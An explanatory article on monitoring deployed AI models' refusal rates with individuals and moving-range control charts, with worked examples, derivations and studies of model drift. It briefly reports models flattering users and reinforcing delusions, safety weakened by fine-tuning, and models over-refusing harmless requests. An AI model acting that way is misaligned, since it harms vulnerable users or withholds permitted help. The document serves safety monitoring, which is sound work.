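# Control charts for monitoring single-reading safety metrics of deployed AI models

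## Why deployed models are re-tested, and what a control chart does

A control chart plots one measurement in time order, with a centre line and two limits that show how far the measurement usually varies when nothing has changed. Factories have used these charts since the 1920s to decide when a production process needs attention. One version, the individuals and moving-range chart, suits measurements that arrive one at a time, as safety measurements of a deployed AI model tend to. A company or an outside auditor gives the model the same test every day. Each execution of the test is a run, and it produces a single number, the reading. A typical reading is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. A judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, labels each answer as a refusal or not. If the refusal rate falls from 94 percent one day to 92 percent the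 next, the chart helps people decide whether the drop is more than the usual variation.

### How a model changes after it has passed its tests

Developers test language models for harmful behaviour before release, but the result holds only for the system they tested. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models without changing their names. Businesses also fine-tune models, training them further on examples from their own line of work. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and can affect its behaviour outside the intended task. Kaplan cites work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

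A model's behaviour can also change when its parameters have not. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that can differ when the underlying model is the same: its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the safety filters, and the numerical precision of its weights, which operators reduce to save money. In Kaplan's experiments, the reasoning setting also mattered. He fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which up to three quarters was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same parameters produced steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Operators shorten or disable reasoning to cut costs, so a safety reading could change without any update to the model.

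Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds to this list the documents a system retrieves, the policy that governs its refusals, and the people who use it. Xie discusses live interactions, where a change in what users ask can move a score as easily as a change in the model. A fixed test uses the same requests each time, so a lasting change in the refusal rate must come from the system or the judge.

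### Two studies of models that changed

The best-known early evidence that deployed models change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, both now obsolete. In one task, the researchers gave the models 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21 percent of the questions in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2 percent to 8 percent.

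Some of this change may be noise, which the study measured on a different task. The researchers put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and found that 27 percent of the answers had changed. They then ran each version twice. Between its two runs, the March version gave different answers to 2.8 percent of the questions and the June version to 7.0 percent, even though the randomness setting was almost zero. The 27 percent is therefore well beyond what an unchanged model would produce.

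The sensitive questions have no such comparison. GPT-4's drop of 16 questions out of 100 is hard to attribute to chance, but GPT-3.5's rise of six is hard to interpret without a repeat run. The survey figures don't apply directly to these changes because they count individual answers that flipped. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so two runs can disagree on 7 percent of the questions and still have nearly the same overall percentage.

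The study also shows that a real drop in a reading does not always mean the model has become worse at the task. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which kept the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June.

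Chen and colleagues compared dated snapshots, so customers could see that there were two versions. Kirgis and colleagues instead tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an undated name that, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. In each conversation a second model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracies or showing signs of mania for 20 turns. GPT-5 scored every reply for negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark on which they had built their test, using only the 14 opening prompts common to both.

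In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o, tested through the API both times, scored about the same. The two rounds were separate efforts, but a difference in set-up that distorted all the scores would presumably have changed GPT-4o's as well. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because two research assistants who also graded the October conversations by hand gave average scores of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a much smaller ratio than the judge's.

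Two readings two months apart cannot show whether the change came overnight or in steps, or how much the score normally varies over two weeks. This missing information matters little for a tenfold reversal but a great deal when a refusal rate falls by two percentage points.

### Why readings come singly

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A company sends its deployed model the same 500 harmful requests every morning, so that each request is worth 0.2 of a percentage point. Over the first twenty days the refusal rate, in percent, is:

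| Days | Readings in order |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 94.4, 93.2, 93.8, 95.4, 93.6, 94.2, 92.4, 93.4, 95.0, 94.0 |
| 11–20 | 95.2, 93.0, 93.4, 94.4, 95.8, 94.2, 92.8, 93.2, 94.6, 94.0 |

The average is 94.0. The largest overnight change is the fall from 95.2 to 93.0 between days 11 and 12, when the model answered eleven more harmful requests. The fall looks unremarkable among the other eighteen readings, though a manager who saw only those two days might well call a meeting.

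Running the test several times a day and averaging the results would give a steadier figure for that day, but it would take more work and would not show how much results vary between days. Each run needs 500 answers and 500 labels, and some tests are far more laborious. In the part of their study that used the ChatGPT website, Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages between two chatbots by hand. Even with a larger budget, five runs on Monday morning would show only how much the model's random choice of words and the judge's errors change the result within that morning. They would not measure any difference between Monday and Tuesday. If days differ at all, limits based only on Monday's spread would be too narrow, and ordinary day-to-day movement would keep crossing them.

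Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart, faced a version of this problem. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) includes 204 measurements of electrical insulation, which he divided into groups of four because he thought the weather, the observers or the materials might have changed from day to day. Small groups like these work when the spread within a group represents all the usual variation. When the day is the natural unit and days differ, each group has only one member, so the usual spread has to be estimated by comparing one day with the next.

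### Usual variation and findable causes

Shewhart, who worked for the Bell telephone system, described the first control chart in a memo in May 1924. Best and Neuhauser (2006), in *Walter A Shewhart, 1924, and the Hawthorne factory*, date the start of statistical process control to that year. The memo, whose text Hunter reproduces in *The First Control Chart*, proposed a form of inspection report that would show whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. Wheeler (2024), in *A History of the Chart for Individual Values*, classes the memo's example as a chart of individual values. The earliest control chart was therefore rather close to a chart of refusal rates, since both plot one percentage per period in order.

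Shewhart illustrates the idea behind the control chart with an exercise in his 1931 book. Someone who writes the letter *a* and then tries to write another exactly like it will fail, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and countless other small influences affect the result. Yet one person's letters stay recognisably that person's and differ from one another only within a certain range. Shewhart calls a quality controlled when past experience allows us to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

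Shewhart used "chance causes" for the many small influences that nobody can trace individually, and "assignable causes" for those that an investigator can find and remove. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) keep the term "assignable causes" but call the variation from chance causes "common cause" variation. In a refusal rate, common cause variation comes partly from borderline requests that the model declines one day and answers the next. A provider's unannounced update and a new version of the judge are both assignable causes.

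It is hard to tell the two apart by eye. Shewhart plotted a year of monthly defect rates for two kinds of telephone apparatus. Both rates usually stayed near or below 1 percent, and each reached about 3 percent in its worst month. Inspectors checked nearly 500 pieces of type A a month, and two months fell outside the limits. They checked about 150 pieces of type B a month, and no month fell outside the limits. Type B's worst month had 3 defective pieces out of 99, and 3 percent is not unusual in a sample that small.

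Shewhart thought the limits had to be justified by evidence that they worked, not by a theorem. As evidence, he reported that Bell's engineers had followed about thirty mass-produced telephone parts and looked for a cause whenever a monthly figure fell outside its limits. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the share of results in control rose from 68 to 84 percent, and the average defect rate fell from 1.4 to 0.8 percent. Shewhart conceded that these results showed only that points outside the limits led to real causes, and that points inside the limits might have had causes too. By the same standard, the limits are worth using for refusal rates if investigating points outside them regularly turns up a real cause, which their success in telephone manufacture does not guarantee.

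### Baseline, monitoring and two ways to be wrong

An analyst uses a control chart in two stages, which Zwetsloot and colleagues call Phase I and Phase II. In Phase I, the baseline stage, the analyst checks whether past readings plausibly come from one stable system and computes the centre line and limits from them. In Phase II, the monitoring stage, the analyst plots each new reading as it arrives. Zwetsloot and colleagues add an earlier stage for deciding what to measure and how often, and a later one for keeping the limits up to date.

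In the example, the first twenty days are the baseline. The centre line is their average, 94.0, and the control limits are 90.8 and 97.2, calculated from the differences between consecutive days' readings. All twenty readings lie inside the limits, which suggests that the baseline was stable but doesn't prove it. If the provider had replaced the model halfway through, the baseline would mix two systems, and the limits would not describe either of them properly.

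From day 21, a reading outside the limits is a signal to investigate. An unchanged model will eventually produce one by chance. Investigating these false alarms wastes time, and a team that gets too many of them stops checking signals. The opposite error is a missed shift. If the true refusal rate falls from 94 to 92.5 percent, most daily readings will still be above the lower limit of 90.8, and the chart may show no signal for weeks. If the service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day and they resemble the test, it will answer 1,500 more of them each day during that time.

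Narrower limits catch more shifts but also raise more false alarms, and with one reading a day no setting improves both. Shewhart treated the choice as an economic balance between the cost of looking for trouble that does not exist and the cost of overlooking real trouble. He put the limits three sigma from the centre line, where sigma is the standard deviation of the readings while the process is in control. He chose three mainly because experience had shown it to be an acceptable value. A general inequality also guarantees that at least eight ninths of the readings from a stable process fall within three sigma of their average, whatever the shape of their distribution, but this bound is loose. He granted that the best value might differ from one quality to another, and a safety metric may well need a different one, since a real fall in refusals may do far more harm than a wasted investigation.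 Xie describes the same trade-off for language models as one between false alarms and delay in detection.

### Control limits are not safety thresholds

A control chart doesn't show whether 94 percent is good enough, because its limits are calculated from the readings and describe only how the system performs. The required performance is a safety threshold set by a policy, a contract or a regulator. Readings can stay within the control limits and still fail the threshold, or fall outside the limits and still meet it.

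Suppose the company has promised a refusal rate of at least 90 percent. A reading of 90.4 on day 21 would meet that target but fall below the lower control limit. Something has probably changed, and it is better to find the cause while the rate is still above the target. A reading of 98.4 would meet the target easily, but it would also be a signal and could be bad news. The model may have started to decline harmless requests along with the harmful ones, which would raise its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that it declines. Or the judge may have started to count evasive answers as refusals. Another company's model might have a refusal rate that stays between 80 and 86 percent month after month. It would miss the same target every day, yet its chart may never give a signal. Waiting for one would not help, because the low rate is how the system normally behaves.

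The threshold should not replace the lower control limit on the chart, because ordinary variation alone can push a reading below the threshold. If the promise were 93 percent, days 7 and 17 of the example, at 92.4 and 92.8, would count as failures. The company may owe its customers an explanation for both, but a team that looked for a special cause on those two days would most likely find none, because the readings belong to the same variation as the other eighteen. A model that averages 94 percent with this much spread will sometimes dip below 93, and the way to prevent this is to raise the average or reduce the spread.

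## Computing the limits from moving ranges

Computing control limits from daily readings takes two averages, one subtraction per day and one multiplication. The invented example below uses a smaller test than the 500-request one so that the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. A company sends the same 200 harmful requests to its deployed model once a day, so each request accounts for half a percentage point of the refusal rate. The table gives the refusal rate on the twenty baseline days and the moving range, which is the absolute difference between a reading and the one before it.

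| Days | Refusal rate (%) | Moving range |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 94.5, 95.0, 94.0, 94.5, 96.0 | none, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 6–10 | 95.5, 95.0, 93.5, 94.0, 95.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 |
| 11–15 | 96.5, 95.5, 94.5, 94.5, 93.0 | 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0.0, 1.5 |
| 16–20 | 94.0, 95.5, 95.0, 96.0, 93.5 | 1.0, 1.5, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 |

The mean reading is 94.75. Day 1 has no previous reading, so there are nineteen moving ranges. They sum to 19.0 and average 1.00. The limits of the individuals chart are 2.66 times the average moving range above and below the mean, at 92.09 and 97.41. The moving-range chart plots the right-hand column of the table, with a centre line at 1.00 and an upper limit 3.267 times as high, at 3.27. Software menus usually list the pair as an I-MR chart, and some authors call it an XmR chart.

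With these limits, the chart signals if the model answers 5 or fewer, or 16 or more, of the 200 harmful requests. All twenty baseline readings and all nineteen moving ranges fall inside their limits.

The company now fixes the limits and plots five new days:

| Day | Refusal rate (%) | Moving range | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 94.0 | 0.5 | none |
| 22 | 95.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 23 | 93.0 | 2.0 | none |
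| 24 | 92.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 25 | 91.5 | 1.0 | individuals chart |

On day 25 the model answered 17 harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell below 92.09%. The moving-range chart gave no signal, because the rate had dropped 3.5 points over three days in steps of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, none of which is unusual for this model. A moving range measures the size of a single step, so it doesn't show how far the rate has moved over several steps.

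### Where 2.66 and 3.267 come from

Both multipliers follow from the assumption that the readings are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation sigma. The difference between two such readings is also normal, and its mean is zero because both readings have the same mean. Its variance is twice that of a single reading, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2 × sigma.

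The moving range is the absolute value of that difference. For a normal quantity centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times the standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives

average moving range = √2 × √(2/π) × sigma = 2 sigma/√π ≈ 1.128 sigma.

An analyst can therefore estimate sigma by dividing the average moving range by 1.128, which gives 0.89 percentage points in the example. The limits belong three sigma above and below the mean. Since 3/1.128 is 2.66, that distance is 2.66 times the average moving range.

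The upper limit of the moving-range chart lies three standard deviations above its centre line, using the standard deviation of the moving range itself. The mean square of the difference between successive readings is 2 sigma², and the square of its average absolute value is 4 sigma²/π. Subtracting gives a variance of 0.727 sigma² and a standard deviation of 0.8525 sigma. The centre line is at 1.128 sigma, so the limit is 1.128 + 3 × 0.8525 = 3.686 sigma. Dividing by 1.128 converts this to 3.267 average moving ranges (some tables print 3.268 because of rounding). The lower limit comes out negative, which is impossible for a moving range, so software sets it to zero. *Methods and formulas for moving range chart*, a help page for the statistics program Minitab, lists 1.128 and 0.8525 as d2 and d3, the symbols used in most manuals.

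Unlike limits based on the binomial distribution, this calculation does not use the fact that each reading is a percentage of 200 requests. It does assume that the readings are normally distributed. *Individuals and Moving Range Charts*, a chapter in the manual for the statistics program NCSS, warns that the estimate of sigma is accurate only if the readings are normal. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Hazardous Ideas About Charts for Individual Values* that this caution misses the point, since Shewhart wanted limits that keep false alarms rare and did not need their rate to be exact. Both can be right, because the number 1.128 depends on the normal distribution, but a chart may still be useful when that number is somewhat off.

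### Why the standard deviation is the wrong default

Any spreadsheet can compute the standard deviation of the twenty readings directly. On this baseline the result is 0.92, close to the 0.89 estimated from the moving ranges. Three standard deviations either side of the mean then gives limits of 91.98 and 97.52, and day 25 would be a signal with either method.

The limits from the two methods diverge when the baseline contains a change that nobody knew about. Suppose the provider had replaced the model after day 10 with a version that refused less, lowering each of the last ten baseline readings by 4 points. Day 11 would be 92.5 instead of 96.5, and day 12 would be 91.5 instead of 95.5.

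| | Original baseline | Last ten days lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94.75 | 92.75 |
| Average moving range | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Limits from moving ranges | 92.09 and 97.41 | 89.95 and 95.55 |
| Baseline readings outside them | 0 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.92 | 2.20 |
| Limits from standard deviation | 91.98 and 97.52 | 86.14 and 99.36 |
| Baseline readings outside them | 0 | 0 |

The average moving range rises by 5 percent and the standard deviation by 138 percent. The standard deviation depends on how far the readings lie from the overall mean, and the drop increases that distance from an average of 0.75 points to 1.95. Eighteen of the nineteen moving ranges compare two days with the same version of the model, so the drop cancels out of them. Only the range between days 10 and 11 changes, from 1.5 to 2.5. The example slightly favors the method because the original series happened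 to rise that day, which offset part of the drop. Without that rise, the average moving range could have reached at most 1.21.

Limits computed from the standard deviation miss a drop halfway through the baseline, however large it is. Each reading lies roughly half the drop from the overall mean, while three standard deviations come to at least one and a half times the drop. The refusal rate could fall from 95 percent to 15 percent and every reading would still be inside the limits. With moving ranges, the drop moves each limit away from the mean by only about 0.14 times the size of the drop, so a large drop is easier to see than a small one.

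A team that accepted the limits from the standard deviation would be running a model whose refusal rate had already fallen from about 95 to 91 percent. The next signal would not come until the rate reached 86 percent, when the model would be answering 28 of 200 harmful requests.

Real measurements show the same effect. Wheeler's 1997 column *Good Limits From Bad Data (Part I)* uses twenty batch weights from a factory log. Their average was 934 and their average moving range was 32.63, which gave limits of 847.2 and 1,020.8. The chart with these limits had three signals. The standard deviation of all the weights was 56.68, which gave limits of 764 and 1,104 and no signals.

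Shewhart's charts of small groups, which predate the moving range, base their limits on the spread within each group so that differences between groups can stand out. *Find the Signals by Filtering Out the Noise* (Wheeler, 2025) demonstrates this on 24 values in three groups of eight. Moving one group down by two units and another up by four raised the estimate of sigma from all the values together from 1.57 to 3.32, while the estimate from the spread within groups stayed at 1.58. The moving range, which Wheeler credits to W. J. Jennett in 1941, treats each pair of neighbouring readings as a group of two. A shift in the readings still affects this estimate, because one pair always straddles the change.

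Some practitioners doubt that the choice of method matters. Wheeler (2010) argued against using the standard deviation in *Individual Charts Done Right and Wrong*. A reader commented that in 16 years of running control charts, the two methods had never disagreed about which readings were outliers. The reader added that Wheeler's own example had seven readings in a row below the average, which many authors would already treat as a warning. Wheeler answered that one real counterexample was enough, and that using the standard deviation assumes the stability the chart is supposed to test.

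The point about the seven readings is fair. In the altered baseline above, the first ten readings are above the centre line and the last ten are below it, and anyone who looked at the plot would notice, whatever the limits. But when a script computes limits for forty safety tests overnight, no one is looking at the plots.

### What the moving range costs

When the baseline is clean, the standard deviation estimates sigma more efficiently than moving ranges do. Cryer and Ryan showed in 1990 that moving ranges are "very inefficient" by comparison for independent normal readings, and they recommended the standard deviation for monitoring future readings.

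With 20 readings, the estimate of sigma from moving ranges has a standard error of about 21 percent of sigma, compared with about 16 percent for the estimate from the standard deviation. The moving ranges of 20 readings are therefore about as precise as the standard deviation of 13. Wheeler, who likes to have 20 to 25 readings in a baseline, gives an equivalent figure for 25 in his 2026 column. The moving ranges of those 25 readings have 15 degrees of freedom, so they give about as much information on the spread as the standard deviation of 16 readings.

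In the example, the distance from the centre line to each limit is uncertain by about 0.55 points when sigma is estimated from moving ranges and 0.45 points when it is estimated from the standard deviation. The moving-range estimator is "very inefficient", but the extra tenth of a point matters very little here because the refusal rate moves in steps of half a point and the limits run from 86 to 99.

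Squaring the successive differences instead of taking their absolute values barely improves the precision. Hoel (1946), in *The Efficiency of the Mean Moving Range*, proved that the two methods are nearly equally efficient in large samples. Precision is lost because only neighbouring readings are compared. Twenty readings form 190 pairs, and the average absolute difference over all of them would estimate sigma almost as precisely as the standard deviation does. But in the altered baseline, 100 of those pairs would straddle the drop, and the protection against it would be gone. Comparing only neighbours makes the estimate robust as well as imprecise, so the robustness can't be kept without some of the imprecision.

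In *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts*, Rigdon, Cruthis and Champ (1994) disagree with Cryer and Ryan and recommend limits based on a short-term estimate such as the moving range. They do so even though they found that the individuals chart alone detects changes in spread nearly as well as the two charts together. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Cryer and Ryan's efficiency result applies to a stable process, and an analyst who has only just collected a baseline doesn't yet know whether the process is stable.

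It is sensible to compute both estimates. If they are close, as 0.89 and 0.92 are, the choice hardly affects the limits. If the standard deviation is more than twice the moving-range estimate, as in the altered baseline, the process has probably changed, and switching to the standard deviation because it is more "efficient" would be a mistake. The standard deviation can also be slightly smaller than the moving-range estimate. One of Wheeler's readers found this in factory data, and it can happen by chance in a stable series.

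### The median variant

One lasting change in the metric has little effect on limits computed from moving ranges, but several brief changes distort them more, because a single odd day produces two large moving ranges, one between it and the day before and one between it and the day after.

Suppose the judge malfunctions on days 5, 10 and 17 of the original baseline, and each time the recorded refusal rate is ten points too low, at 86.0, 85.0 and 85.5. Six of the nineteen moving ranges are now between 8.5 and 11.5. The average moving range rises from 1.00 to 3.63, the mean reading falls to 93.25, and the limits become 83.6 and 102.9. All three faulty readings fall within these limits, and the upper limit is above 100%, the highest possible refusal rate.

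The usual remedy is to use the median of the nineteen moving ranges instead of their average. For independent normal readings, half of all moving ranges are smaller than 0.954 sigma, because half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre and the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × sigma. The multiplier for the median is therefore 3 / 0.954 = 3.145, instead of the 2.66 used with the average.

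In the original baseline, the median moving range is 1.0, so the limits are 91.6 and 97.9, slightly wider than before, and day 25 is still a signal. With the three faulty days included, the median moving range is still 1.0, and limits drawn around the mean are 90.1 and 96.4. All three faulty days fall outside these limits, but so does day 11's normal reading of 96.5, because the faulty readings lower the mean. Using the median reading, 94.5, as the centre line gives limits of 91.4 and 97.6, and only the faulty days fall outside. SPC for Excel's *Medians and the Individuals Control Chart* (2020) suggests that changing the centre line helps less than changing the moving range. That is often true, but with three faulty days out of twenty, it is worth changing both.

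Another remedy is to drop every moving range above 3.267 times the average and then recalculate the average once. *Screened I Chart*, a chapter on the R package qicharts2, describes this rule, which goes back to Lloyd Nelson in 1982. In the chapter's example of 24 values, the rule removes a single moving range of 17, which lowers the average from 5 to 4.45 and makes a reading of 28 a signal. qicharts2 applies the rule by default. A reader of Wheeler's 2010 column encountered the same rule in another program, which reported an average moving range of 257 where Wheeler had 356. Anyone comparing charts from two programs should check this setting first.

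Screening would not have helped with the faulty judge, because the cut-off would have been 3.267 × 3.63, or 11.9, and the largest moving range was only 11.5. Enough bad days will raise the cut-off above their own moving ranges. The median stays reliable as long as fewer than half the moving ranges are affected. Each isolated fault affects two moving ranges, so a baseline of twenty readings can contain up to four such faults.

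The median moving range is not always safer than the average. SPC for Excel applies it to the lengths of 150 customer service calls, where it lowers the upper limit from 31.44 to 27.18 minutes and raises the number of signals from four to six. The page presents the two extra signals as a gain but identifies no cause for them, and they may well be false alarms. Call lengths are heavily skewed, and the median moving range was 69 percent of the average. A stable series would give the same ratio if it followed the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, whereas normally distributed readings would give about 85 percent.

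For refusal rates, the median moving range can change only in coarse steps. With 200 requests, every moving range is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, and so is the median of nineteen of them. If three of the moving ranges of 1.0 in the original baseline had been 0.5, the average would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.92, but the median would have halved from 1.0 to 0.5. Limits computed from the median would then have been half as far apart, at 93.2 and 96.3, and several ordinary days would have been outside them.

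Programs also differ on the median-based upper limit for the moving-range chart. Wheeler multiplies the median moving range by 3.865. JMP's *Statistical Details for Median Moving Range Charts* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to multiplying it by 3.68, because the formula adds three standard deviations to the median moving range instead of to the estimated mean moving range.

For a test of this size, the average moving range is the better default. Quality Magazine also reserves the median for extreme cases. The median is still easy to compute as a check, and a gap like the one between 3.63 and 1.0 is a good reason to look for bad days in the baseline before using any limits.

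## Where the variation between runs comes from

The moving ranges of the twenty baseline days give a sigma of 0.89 percentage points, an estimate that requires no theory of why the refusal rate varies from day to day. A common shortcut is the binomial formula, which needs no baseline. For a model that refuses 94.75 percent of 200 requests on average, it gives a standard deviation of 1.58 points, nearly twice the measured figure. The two figures differ mainly because the company sends the same requests every day.

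### The same requests, answered again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on Monday and answer the same request on Tuesday. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Wang calls the variation from drawing one set of questions rather than another equally good set data noise. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. A company that repeats a fixed test sees only the prediction noise. A different set of 200 requests would have given a different average, but that difference is the same every day, so it adds no variation to the chart.

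Kaplan measured how much a model's results vary between runs. He tested 40 set-ups, each a model with a particular fine-tuning and reasoning setting, and asked each one every question twice, so the true difference between the two rounds was zero. On a 180-question test of self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources and powers it doesn't need, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points, although the average difference over all 40 set-ups was only 0.6. The 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

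How much a fixed test varies depends on how many of its requests are borderline. Let p_i be the probability that the judge records a refusal for request i, and let the n requests be independent of one another. Each request adds p_i(1 − p_i) to the variance of the number of refusals. Dividing that number by n divides its variance by n², so

variance of the refusal rate = (1/n²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = [p(1 − p) − Var(p_i)]/n.

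Here p is the average of the p_i and Var(p_i) is their variance across the requests. The second step follows because the average of the squared p_i equals p² + Var(p_i). The binomial formula, p(1 − p)/n, is the special case where every request has the same chance of refusal.

Suppose the model always refuses 183 of the 200 requests, always answers 4, and refuses the other 13 half the time. It then refuses 189.5 on average, or 94.75 percent. Only the 13 borderline requests vary, so the number of refusals has a variance of 13 × 0.25 = 3.25 and a standard deviation of 1.8 requests, or 0.90 percentage points. This is almost exactly the estimate from the moving ranges. Other mixes would fit as well, but the binomial assumption that the model is equally likely to refuse the crudest request and the most ambiguous is hard to believe.

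After twenty days the company has twenty labels for each request, so it can estimate the mix from its own records. Wang recommends estimating prediction noise from such records rather than from the overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers. The company can also use the records to check the chart. If the sigma calculated from the records is close to 0.89, randomness in the answers accounts for the day-to-day movement. If the moving ranges give a clearly larger sigma than the records do, something is shifting many requests together.

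The standard chart for proportions, the p-chart, uses the binomial formula. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives its limits as p ± 3√[p(1 − p)/n]. In the example, these are 90.0 and 99.5 percent, compared with 92.1 and 97.4 percent on the individuals chart. The p-chart limits are 5.3 measured sigmas from the centre line, so day 25's refusal rate of 91.5 percent would not have produced a signal. The model would have had to answer 20 harmful requests, instead of 16, to trigger an investigation.

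*p-charts Don't Work for Arbitrary Per Cent Data* (2016) lists four conditions for using the binomial model. A refusal test easily meets the first two, because its items can be counted and each falls into one of two classes. It doesn't meet the third, that every item has the same probability of falling into a given class, because a useful test mixes blatant requests with doubtful ones. The fourth condition is that one item's result must not affect another's.

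Repeated benchmark runs also vary less than binomial intervals suggest. For *Mizan*, a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) ran 27 systems twice on the same 190 automatically scored items. Overall scores changed by 0.5 points on average and by about 1.2 at most, well within the 95 percent intervals for the individual scores. Those intervals include variation from the choice of questions, which was the same in both runs.

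### Fresh requests and changing conditions

If the company drew 200 new requests each morning from a large pool with the same mix, data noise would add Var(p_i)/n to the chart's variance. This is exactly the amount that using fixed requests removes, so the total would again be p(1 − p)/n. In the example, 1.30 points of data noise and 0.89 points of prediction noise combine to 1.58 points. The p-chart would then be correct, but the variance would be more than three times as large as with fixed requests, making small changes harder to detect.

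Fresh requests can even raise the variation above the binomial figure if groups of them are rewordings of the same question. Kaplan asked each self-interest question in six wordings. Because a model tends to answer all six alike, the variance of his comparisons was up to three times what independent replies would have given. A team that generates each day's test by rewording a few dozen new ideas would have the same problem.

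Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, reduces the variation between runs of a fixed test. On a programming test, Wang found that most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8 was prediction noise (variation in the model's answers to the same question), while most of it at 0.2 was data noise (variation from the choice of questions). The total was about the same at both temperatures. But a lower temperature can also change the average score, and if customers use the model at 0.8, a chart made at 0.2 doesn't track the model as they use it.

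Some conditions, such as the wording of a model's standing instructions, affect the whole run. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biology requests in May 2026 and tried other wordings of the standing instructions on five of them. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A monitoring team can keep its own instructions constant, but it can't see those a provider adds.

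The evidence that servers contribute to the variation is weaker. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers. In one comparison, the later server read 2.8 points lower, and the interval for the difference just excluded zero. When he excluded replies that had misunderstood the question but that the judge had labelled anyway, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Much of the apparent server effect may therefore have come from the labelling.

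Whatever its source, a condition that changes from day to day adds a variance of its own, so that approximately

variance of a reading = [p(1 − p) − Var(p_i)]/n + variance between days.

The first term shrinks as the test grows and the second does not. Suppose the days differ by a standard deviation of half a point. With 200 requests of the mix above, sigma is 1.03 points and the binomial formula still gives 1.58. With 5,000 requests, sigma is 0.53 and the formula gives 0.32, so the p-chart would now have limits that are too narrow and produce a stream of false alarms. The two errors happen to cancel at around 1,340 requests. (Conditions that last for several days cause a different problem, because neighbouring readings then resemble each other.)

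### The judge's share

Each p_i in the formula is the probability of a recorded refusal, so it already includes the judge's randomness. To measure that randomness separately, Kaplan had his judge label 600 stored replies a second time, and 98.5 percent of the labels stayed the same. In six comparisons on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96 percent. He concludes that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge does.

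That conclusion may not carry over to a model whose answers hardly vary. Suppose the judge in the worked example also changed 1.5 percent of its labels on a second pass, or three out of 200. The judge alone would then give the reading a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which would account for nearly half of the measured variance. The highest share in Kaplan's figures, 16 percent, came from a comparison of two models that both gave the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time. Relabelling one day's stored answers takes little effort and shows whether the conclusion holds for a particular test.

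A judge that makes the same mistakes every day is less of a problem for a control chart than for a safety claim, because a constant bias cancels when readings are compared with one another. The bias no longer cancels if the monitored model changes its style. Weidener and colleagues compared a simple phrase-matching rule with a panel of three judge models on 150 replies. The two methods agreed on 97.3 percent, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the rule had missed. If a model began to hedge more of its refusals, such a rule would miss more of them, and the model would appear to have become less safe.

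The definition of a refusal matters more than the judge's errors. In the same study, the models' overall refusal rate was 30.2 percent when only direct and indirect refusals counted. Adding off-topic and truncated replies raised it to 31.5 percent, and adding replies that helped only in part raised it to 47.3 percent. A chart can use any of these definitions, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

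Rewording a judge's instructions can change its labels even when the meaning stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction, and repeated each wording unchanged to measure how inconsistent the judges ordinarily were. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks, but the loss reached the preset threshold for practical importance on only two. None of the tasks was refusal detection, so the size of the effect on refusal labels is unknown. It still makes sense to freeze the judge's version and instructions, and to keep every answer so that a new judge can relabel the baseline.

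### Empty replies

Sometimes the model returns nothing, perhaps because the call timed out, the model used up its allowance of tokens (the word fragments it writes in) before answering, or a filter withheld the reply. The script that computes the reading has to classify these cases. Weidener and colleagues counted replies withheld by a content filter as refusals. In a separate set of 15 requests that any well-behaved model should decline, they also counted empty replies as refusals.

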